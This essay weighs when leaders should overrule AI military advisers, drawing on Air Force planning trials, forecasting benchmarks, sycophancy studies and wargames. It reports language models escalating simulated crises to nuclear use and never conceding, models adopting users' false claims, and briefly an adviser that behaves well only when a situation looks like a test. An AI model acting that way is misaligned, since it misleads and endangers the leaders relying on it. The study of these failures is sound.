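In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI and human planners in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For the third experiment, six companies and a military team built tools to draw up courses of action, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. A bomber's course of action, for example, has to cover its route, its refuelling and the suppression of air defences along the way. In an Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that 97 percent of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the machines took less than a minute. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable.

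The 97 percent came from a single company's tool. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software saw the problem. A staff at war would have to do that work first, so the one-minute figure leaves out part of the job. Comparing the best machine with typical people also overstates the machine's advantage, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the name of whoever judged them. One officer who took part called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not finished.

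In the second experiment, in July 2025, the tools chose weapons for targets and did less well. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), they were about as accurate as people, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans weren't viable. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors hallucinations, although in this example the software seems to have failed to account for a constraint rather than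 produced false information. The organisers saw no hallucinations in the third experiment, but the simulation couldn't fully model weather, so people added its effects by hand.

News reports on the 2026 rounds have mostly been about speed. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) quotes the project's director as seeing a "significant acceleration" in decisions during a follow-up in May. The analysis was still under way at the time.

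A plan is viable if it could work with the fuel, time and forces available, which is far from ensuring victory. The air strike that the Joint Chiefs urged on Kennedy in 1962 was probably viable, since the Air Force had the aircraft and knew where to send them, but it might have started a nuclear war. The two releases on the 2025 experiments also don't report how often officers rejected a machine's plan, or whether they were right to.

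### AI against the best forecasters

Forecasting offers better evidence about strategy, because people and AI systems have predicted thousands of events whose outcomes are now known. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people selected by researchers for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, according to the institute's July 2026 paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some of the test's questions are generated from data such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

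In September, an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had described good AI results in such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than results from strict contests, although he works with an AI forecasting company. Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots lost by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that they lost by only 0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

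Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the ForecastBench comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, under severe time pressure and without working in teams. The institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable as the human results age, and plans a new round with superforecasters. But the firm's other main argument was the superforecasters' wide lead on market questions in April, which had disappeared by July.

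Some systems may also be relying on other people's judgment. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the hundreds of AI forecasters with enough results to test had reliably beaten the market price it was given. Human superforecasters hadn't either, so this doesn't show that AI forecasts worse than people. But a president asking about a secret plan will have no market price to give his adviser.

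An AI system that matches superforecasters but doesn't beat them may already predict better than anyone in a war cabinet, because generals and presidents don't get their jobs by forecasting well. These tournaments didn't test whether it does.

They also mostly leave out the conditional questions that advice depends on, such as "Will the enemy ask for terms by March if we bomb his air bases?" Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

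Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments tend to bomb when a war is already going badly, a forecaster may rightly expect defeat to follow bombing even if the bombing helps. A leader deciding whether to bomb needs to know what the bombing would cause. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

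An adviser can also score very well and still be useless for warning of escalation. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a much older model, on whether conflict would escalate in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It never predicted escalation, so it was right 115 times, or 96 percent of the time, but it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the countries' names caught all five. Its score implies 17 false alarms, which would make it right only 86 percent of the time, but a government worried about surprise attack should still prefer it.

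### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it, a regular environment and practice with feedback. Klein had studied fire commanders whose hunches were often right. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had confidently judged which recruits would make good officers, then learned that his predictions were nearly worthless. An environment is regular when the signs an expert can see reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert can learn to read them only if the feedback is prompt and clear.

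A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples, because in both the best moves reliably improve the odds. But some parts of war are much more regular than others.

Tactics come closest to meeting both conditions. A missile has a known range, and crews can practise an interception many times and learn within minutes whether it worked. The lessons hold until the enemy changes his equipment or methods.

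In a military campaign, fuel consumption and road capacity follow rules that a planner can learn, but the enemy's next move often doesn't. Feedback may take months, and it can be hard to interpret even when it comes quickly. Lincoln knew within eight days that his trap for Stonewall Jackson had failed, but he didn't know whether to blame the plan or slow generals.

Both conditions mostly fail in grand strategy. Clemenceau had no long series of similar cases from which to learn whether giving up the Rhineland would lead to another war, and Foch's prediction of one took twenty years to come true.

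Practice on simulated wars may make up for some of the feedback an AI adviser lacks, but it can't make the enemy's behaviour more regular. AI research, for example, has recently advanced faster than either human or AI forecasters expected. According to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. AI did solve one, and he says that forecasters have underestimated its progress every year.

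### How many decisions would show it?

Suppose the best generals choose well in 60 percent of decisions and an adviser does so in 70 percent. The leader doesn't know the adviser's true rate and can only count its successes. An adviser no better than the generals will sometimes do just as well by luck:

| Decisions | Expected successes of a 70% adviser | Chance that a 60% adviser does at least as well |
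|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 38% |
| 20 | 14 | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | 10% |
| 100 | 70 | 2% |

A hundred decisions are too few, because an adviser with a 70 percent success rate will have fewer than 70 successes nearly half the time. Suppose the leader wants a test that an adviser with a 60 percent success rate would pass at most one time in twenty, and one with a 70 percent rate would pass four times in five. He needs about 150 decisions if he already knows the generals' success rate exactly. If he has to measure it on the same decisions, and the generals' errors are independent of the adviser's, he needs about 280.

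The United States fought five large wars between 1945 and 2021, in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq. At that rate, 150 wars would take more than two thousand years.

Each war contains many decisions, but they aren't independent. If the adviser has misjudged the enemy's will to fight, a hundred of its recommendations may fail for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this with a standard formula:

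effective number = total decisions ÷ (1 + (decisions per war − 1) × correlation)

If an adviser's record covers 30 decisions in each of five wars, and results within the same war have a correlation of only 0.2, the 150 decisions provide about as much evidence as 22 independent ones. Developers also replace their models often, so much of the record may come from an adviser no longer in use.

Forecasting tournaments have the same difficulty, even with far more data. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 99 questions on which to compare bots and professionals, and the plausible range for the bots' average score ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, 93 questions were enough to show that the professionals were better, because the gap was so wide. If AI advisers are far better than generals, leaders may also get good evidence quickly, at least about decisions with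 clear results. An adviser that was right 90 percent of the time would need only about 14 independent decisions to have the same chance of passing the leader's test.

### Exercises and simulated wars

Armed forces already use exercises and wargames to get experience without fighting. Exercises with real troops show whether units arrive on time and radios work, but they are expensive, and the people playing the enemy aren't trying to kill anyone. Simulations are cheaper. In late 2025 the Air Force asked companies for wargames in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play against one another or against people. An adviser could fight thousands of these simulated wars in the time a staff takes to plan one.

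But winning them shows only that the adviser is good at the simulation. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, as saying that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood hopes that AI versions of commanders and operators will help. They might, but a simulated Chinese commander is only as good as somebody's theory of Chinese commanders, and China hasn't recently fought a major war against which to check it. If the adviser learned from the same theory, it will do well in the simulation even if the theory is wrong. (How language models behave in simulated crises is a separate problem.)

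Running more simulated wars can't fix this, because they all share the same mistaken assumptions. Testers would learn more by varying the assumptions. If the adviser's plan beats the staff's whether the enemy is bold or cautious, and whether friendly radios work or fail, the result depends less on any one assumption. In the second DASH experiment, a simulation without clouds could not have penalised the infrared weapon.

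### Past wars and future ones

History contains far more wars than any one state has fought, so a tester would have many past cases to use. The tester could give the adviser everything a commander knew on a certain date, ask what will happen next and compare its answer with the record. This is called back-testing, and its serious flaw is that the record may be in the adviser's training data. A model asked to advise Kennedy in October 1962 might warn him about the nuclear warheads in Cuba only because its training data includes what Americans learned thirty years later.

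Telling the model to forget the outcome doesn't reliably work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which models told to "pretend not to know" an outcome did not behave as if they were ignorant of it. Models that search the web have a further problem, because they can come across later articles. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a back-test in which an AI had a Brier score of 0.108 and superforecasters had 0.111. A Brier score is the average squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better. By the developers' own measure, later information had leaked into only 1.65 percent of the search results, but the AI's lead was so small that leaks would account for all of it if they had removed the error from just three questions in a hundred.

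Testers could use wars whose records are still secret, or train a model only on texts written before the war they test it on. They would still learn little about plans from back-testing, because they can see only what followed from the plan the commander chose. If the adviser recommends storming the Confederate line on the Virginia peninsula in April 1862, nobody can look up whether the attack would have worked.

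A cleaner test is to ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. A defence ministry could run such a test in secret on current wars. Each week the adviser, several generals and some superforecasters would write down the chance that a town will fall or that a government will accept a ceasefire. Somebody outside the chain of command would keep the answers until the outcomes were known. Thirty questions a week would produce more than 1,500 results in a year, though many would depend on the same events.

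Such a test can't give away the outcome in advance, and it compares the adviser with the people it might replace. It would be most informative about the next few weeks of fighting and least about grand strategy. It could also fail to catch an adviser that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test.

### The general's record

Generals couldn't pass these tests either. Few have commanded in more than one or two large wars, and armies promote most of them in peacetime. Even a string of victories is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If battles were coin tosses, about three generals in a hundred would win five out of five.

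A leader therefore has no good reason to prefer the general merely because the machine is unproven. If he demands 150 independent decisions from the machine and none from the general, he has already assumed that the general is better. He does have good reason to be cautious about an untested machine's advice on an unfamiliar war, because he knows more about how generals fail than about how machines do. People have studied generals' failures for centuries, whereas experts who had played KataGo for years didn't suspect that it could lose to a player worse than an amateur.

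It is much easier to collect evidence about an AI adviser than about a general. Testers can give the same AI a thousand problems, change one fact in each, give it the whole set again, and repeat the process whenever the developers release a new version. A general would not have time for this and would remember the questions.

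## What do political leaders know that their adviser does not?

An adviser could pass all of these tests and still give bad advice because nobody had told it something important. Such private knowledge is the best ordinary reason for a leader to overrule a better adviser, provided he rarely thinks he has it when he doesn't.

### Four kinds of private knowledge

Some of what a leader knows is secret. He may have a back channel to the enemy, or may have promised an ally something without telling his own staff. Kennedy, for example, privately promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

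A leader may also have met the enemy's leader, and may think he can tell whether the man is bluffing, even if he can't say how.

A leader also knows his country's domestic politics, such as which ministers would resign over a ceasefire and how many deaths the public would accept before turning against the war. An adviser could read every poll and still not know what a coalition partner told the leader in private.

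Finally, the leader knows what he wants from the war and how much risk he will accept to get it. Unlike the other three, this isn't evidence about the world outside his head.

### Why private knowledge matters in a crisis

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing to the likely result beforehand. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 20 on each. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. But if both are certain they will win, each expects 80 from fighting, and no division can give both that much.

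Leaders can reach such different estimates because each knows things the other doesn't. Fearon's examples include military plans, the public's willingness to endure a long war, what allies will do, and how much a leader would sacrifice to get his way (his resolve). Both sides could avoid the war by sharing this information, but they have reasons to lie. If a state gets a better deal by announcing that it will fight, it will announce this whether or not it is true, so the other side learns nothing from the announcement.

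This happened in July 1914, when Austria was preparing to crush Serbia with German support. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria. He expected the truth to make Germany look like the aggressor, lose him the support of the Social Democrats and turn British opinion against him. Fearon thinks he was right about that. But to keep the secret, Bethmann avoided asking the British directly what they would do in a war, and he pretended to go along with their proposal for a peace conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have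 seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Bethmann therefore understood German politics accurately, but he acted on that knowledge in a way that hid the danger from the British and from himself. An adviser who knew why he kept quiet could have pointed out the risk of staying silent.

A military plan can also depend on the leader's own resolve, which an adviser could not learn from any intelligence report. The adviser may recommend threatening the enemy on the assumption that the leader would carry out the threat. A leader who knows he wouldn't has a good reason to reject the plan.

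### Telling the adviser and asking again

Most of the reasons Fearon gives for lying don't apply between a leader and his own adviser, because the two want the same result. The leader can therefore tell the adviser what he knows and ask again. If that information is decisive, a good adviser will change its recommendation, and the leader will not need to override it.

Fearon supports this with work by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann, who argued that two fully rational people with the same information and the same starting assumptions should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. No one is fully rational, so a leader and his adviser may still disagree about a fact after sharing everything they know. If they do, at least one of them has probably reasoned badly, and if the adviser is superhuman, it is more likely to be the leader.

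The method works only if the adviser gives the new information the right weight, and current AI models often don't. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions, each with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer and was correct half the time. When the user made the claim, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time. If an adviser like Sonnet 5 changed its advice after hearing the leader's secret, the leader would learn little about whether the secret was decisive.

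Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. When the claim came from a source the researchers described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A leader who knows a real secret might fail to persuade an adviser like Opus 5 that it is true.

Developers can't easily train a model to resist pressure without also making it resist evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to resist pressure. In one case, a model trained on a fact-checking task abandoned correct answers under pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers after seeing good evidence about 50 points less often. Larger models may be better at telling pressure from evidence, though Shapira and colleagues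 found a similar trade-off in frontier models when they used instructions to discourage sycophancy.

How the leader passes on his information also matters. Before any extra training, all four models in Ma and colleagues' study corrected themselves less often on average when the same evidence was framed as the user's opinion instead of as a reference note. A leader should therefore give the adviser the intercepted message itself, not just his interpretation. He could also tell a fresh copy of the adviser his conclusion without the evidence. If the copy changes its recommendation just as readily, he shouldn't take the original adviser's change of mind as confirmation.

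### Secrets, hunches and undecided aims

Leaders can object to telling the adviser everything because secrets leak. The people who maintain the system might read its records. The adviser's revised plan could also give the secret away. If an enemy air base disappears from the target list, any officer who sees the list may guess that the base's commander is about to surrender.

Secrecy can be valuable enough to justify a worse decision. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well the Japanese army could fight. According to Fearon, they might have got a peaceful settlement by convincing the Russians of its strength, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

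A leader can consult the adviser without exposing the secret so widely. He could use a copy on an isolated computer that only he and a few aides can reach. He could also ask what the adviser would recommend if the base surrendered on Tuesday, and include similar questions with false suppositions so that the record doesn't show which supposition is true. But an adviser asked this way can't judge whether the leader's source is reliable, and the leader may be wrong about that. Secrecy is usually a better reason to limit who sees the question than to avoid asking it.

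Some knowledge is hard to pass on because the leader can't put it into words. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises an argument that AI should complement rather than replace leaders in a crisis, partly because it can't experience fear or trust. A leader who has been frightened in a crisis might recognise fear in an opponent, but a system can learn how frightened people behave without feeling fear, just as a doctor can recognise a disease he has never had.

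After a meeting, the leader can at least tell the adviser that the other man seemed frightened. The adviser can then weigh that impression according to how often the leader's impressions have been right. It can't check the impression against details the leader noticed but couldn't describe, although a recording of the meeting would help.

A leader's aims are even harder to convey to the adviser, since he may not know them until he has to choose. He might sincerely say that he would accept 500 civilian deaths to end the war, then find that he can't approve a plan that would kill 500 people in a particular town.

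The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, may have had an experience like this in September 1938. He had supported negotiating with Hitler over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. But when he saw Hitler's terms, he told the Cabinet that Hitler was dictating them as though he had already won a war. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Halifax's overnight change of mind "a horrible blow". Halifax had partly changed his opinion of Hitler, but he also seems to have discovered which terms he couldn't accept.

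A leader in that position is right to reject the plan, but he doesn't need to write his own. He can tell the adviser what he has just learned about his aims and ask for another plan. The adviser could also help him discover those aims earlier by showing him several plans with different drawbacks before he has to decide. If he has only ten minutes, there may be no time for either, and a veto may be the only way to act on what he has learned.

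### How well do leaders read their enemies?

Leaders often put great trust in their impressions of one another. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially from personal meetings, while intelligence services mostly inferred an enemy's intentions from the number and quality of its weapons. Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, said that when he and the president disagreed about the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, he had to allow for the fact that Carter had met Brezhnev and he hadn't.

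Later events give some indication of who judged the enemy correctly, a question Yarhi-Milo didn't try to settle. Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon", and he told the Cabinet that Hitler would not go back on his word, although some ministers pointed to promises Hitler had already broken. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, had far more contact with German officials than Chamberlain did, but days before the invasion he still thought Hitler as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

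Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had been much closer to the truth since 1934. He concluded that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. His evidence included Germany's actions, Hitler's writings, and German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Most of this was public, so an AI adviser would have had it too.

Reagan's record is better, and he seems to have understood Mikhail Gorbachev sooner than American intelligence analysts did. By mid-1988 he had decided, in large part because of his meetings with Gorbachev, that the Soviet Union no longer had hostile aims. American intelligence estimates didn't change until about a year later. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, analysts still warned in one estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

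Two cases can't show how often personal impressions are right, but the difference between them is suggestive. Gorbachev was also making concessions, such as withdrawing Soviet troops from Afghanistan, that supported Reagan's impression of him, while Hitler's actions contradicted Chamberlain's impression. Fearon's argument explains why a leader's actions matter, since an enemy with a reason to lie can do it in person, and a private meeting lets him tell the lie directly to the one person who can overrule everyone else.

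Reagan's success is also weaker support for overruling a superhuman adviser than it appears. He did better than analysts who paid too much attention to missiles and too little to what Gorbachev was doing, a mistake that a superhuman adviser presumably wouldn't make.

The British military made a similar mistake. In April 1938 the Chiefs of Staff estimated, largely by counting German forces, that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. A leader who distrusted that estimate would have been right, but he wouldn't have needed private knowledge, because that November the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war for the autumn of 1939.

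### Combining private knowledge with a prediction

Experiments suggest that people who have information an algorithm lacks use that information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they didn't. This habit increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent.

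Showing people which information the algorithm had already used reduced their errors by 25 percent. In another experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked cut errors by 34 percent.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much their private information should change an algorithm's prediction, instead of asking for their own prediction. Suppose an adviser predicts that a besieged garrison will hold out for 40 days. The leader knows from a back channel that some of its food has spoiled, and he would predict 20 days. If his staff average the two predictions, they get 30. But his figure is low mainly because he underestimates the garrison's ammunition, which the adviser has already counted. If the staff instead ask him how much the spoiled food should change the adviser's prediction, he may subtract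 five days, which gives 35.

The paper proves that asking for the adjustment produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and its experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage is greatest when people are bad at using the information the algorithm already has. It shrinks when they are bad at using their private information, which asking for an adjustment doesn't correct. In the siege, asking for an adjustment would not help a leader who thought that a little spoiled food meant immediate surrender.

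Overconfidence makes that second mistake likely. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI mainly because they overestimated their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. A leader may be especially prone to overestimate his private information because it was hard to get and few other people can contradict him about it.

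Results were more encouraging at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students at risk of failing and human advisers decided how to help. The advisers learned about money problems, family circumstances and career plans that weren't in the algorithm's data. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined whether the advisers' choices were still related to students' later results after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. They estimated that two out of three interventions were plausibly well targeted in this way. The better bail judges also stood out for how they used facts their algorithm lacked.

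The Georgia State advisers had some advantages over a war leader. Five of them held 5,269 meetings, and they could ask a student what was wrong. The algorithm flagged students who needed help, and the advisers mostly added to its warnings rather than rejecting a plan it had made.

A leader's private knowledge is most useful when it offsets the adviser's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can reliably gain from combining human and AI predictions when their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to err high when the other errs low. A president who knows his coalition well and an adviser that is good at logistics may not meet this condition, because both may be too optimistic about how soon the war will end.

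### Who has the last word on facts and aims

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) presents a simple model in which neither side can find the right decision alone. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. It can detect whether the shelf is about to collapse, but it doesn't know how much its human supervisor cares about accidents compared with speed. The supervisor knows her own priorities but can't tell whether the shelf is sound. By her values, the plan is worth 430 if it is and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a faulty shelf at 30 percent, so the plan's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it.

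Suppose a robot knows that a shelf is faulty, but its user doesn't. Stopping to ask her about the plan would take time, and the robot expects her to approve it anyway, so it goes ahead and the shelf collapses. They could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand that a question from the robot means it has seen a danger. Similarly, a political leader who shares his secrets with a military adviser also needs the adviser to tell him which of its facts would change his mind.

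The supervisor has no special authority on whether the shelf is sound, so if she insists that it is and the robot's sensors show otherwise, she is probably wrong. But the robot can't correct her about how much she minds an accident. It can show her that her preferences conflict, or describe a consequence she hadn't considered. If she then still prefers the slower method, that method serves her aims better.

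Three of the leader's four kinds of private knowledge are therefore claims that a better-informed adviser could refute. The leader may currently know more about whether an ally will keep a promise, whether an enemy is bluffing and whether voters will accept 10,000 deaths, but these are questions of fact. The fourth, whether he should ask voters to accept those deaths, is a question about aims, and he has the final say on it, subject to the law and the voters.

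Leaders can easily present a disagreement about facts as one about aims. Suppose an adviser estimates a 5 percent chance that a raid will escalate, and the president rejects it, saying he isn't willing to risk a wider war. He may think the adviser has underestimated the risk. His staff could ask whether he would approve the raid if he believed the estimate. If he would, he is disputing a forecast, and his authority over aims is no reason to think he is right.

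### Writing down the reason

Before overriding the adviser, a leader could write down what he knows, how he knows it and what he expects to happen as a result. He would then show the note to the adviser and ask for its advice again. If the information is too sensitive to show the adviser, he could seal the note and leave it with someone outside his office. This would take minutes, so only the most urgent decisions would leave no time for it. A leader who can't name any fact or aim that the adviser lacks would at least discover this before he acted.

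Somebody could later compare the notes with what happened. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* describes a way to do this when there are enough cases. It groups cases that look the same to the algorithm, then checks whether the expert's judgments still help predict their outcomes. If they do, the expert is using information the algorithm doesn't have. The evidence would be weaker for actions than for predictions. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records alone can't establish that an expert chose the right people to help, and the same applies to a leader's choice of which plans to reject.

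A leader overrides his adviser too rarely for the overrides alone to provide much of a track record. He could add to it by writing down a forecast after every summit, call with an ally and count of coalition votes, whether or not he disagrees with the adviser. Chamberlain's letter to his sister was almost a note of this kind, since it was dated and contained a claim about Hitler that could be checked against later events. If the Cabinet had kept such notes from everyone who advised it on Germany, it could have compared Chamberlain's earlier forecasts with four years of Vansittart's by September 1938.

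## How do AI models behave in simulated crises compared with people?

A leader may also want to overrule an adviser because it seems too ready to fight. There is some reason to worry about this, because language models have often escalated simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war. But people escalate in wargames too, so the models' behaviour is hard to judge without knowing what people do in a similar position.

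### How often people use nuclear weapons in wargames

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so wargames provide much of the evidence about what people would do in a nuclear crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players, including officials, officers, academics and students, formed 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory.

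No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of the game's two scenarios. In the harsher one, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. In that scenario, 81 percent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 percent used nuclear weapons. Every team that used them had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in such a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable to one.

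People went much further in a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which researchers from MIT and the Washington think tank CSIS ran 15 times. Cancian and Heginbotham report in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing. Players used them in eight of the games, according to Fang (2024) in *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*. The rate of nuclear use among people therefore ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the scenario.

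The comparison also depends on which people are playing. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 American wargames, played between 1958 and 1972, in which senior officials faced a possible nuclear war. The officials held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Very few of the records mention ethics. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), a review of Pauly's work, notes that these officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

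The format of a game may also affect how players behave. Games that mathematicians designed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, quickly escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. Players in RAND's more immersive games showed more restraint and sometimes made moral judgments, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021).

None of these rates predicts what a real cabinet would do. The players knew that nobody would die, and Schneider's teams chose from a list of 16 actions against an opponent who never replied. Ludvik adds that some of the Cold War scenarios may have given players little reason to use nuclear weapons. Still, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official who had played in some of the Cold War games said the crisis showed how realistic they were.

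### The first experiments with language models

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model without the usual training on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. No people played the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have escalated less.

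*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and AI models in the same wargame, which had no nuclear option. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president on a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the first move, Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the second, a new AI-controlled American weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

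GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the game, each simulating whole teams. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions, and found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where they did differ, the models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

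The models were imitating the experts rather than giving their best advice, and they did it poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the players hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony".

### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led a nuclear-armed superpower over 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

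At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

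No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list of actions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent but conceded nothing. Kennedy, by contrast, made a concession when he promised to remove the missiles from Turkey.

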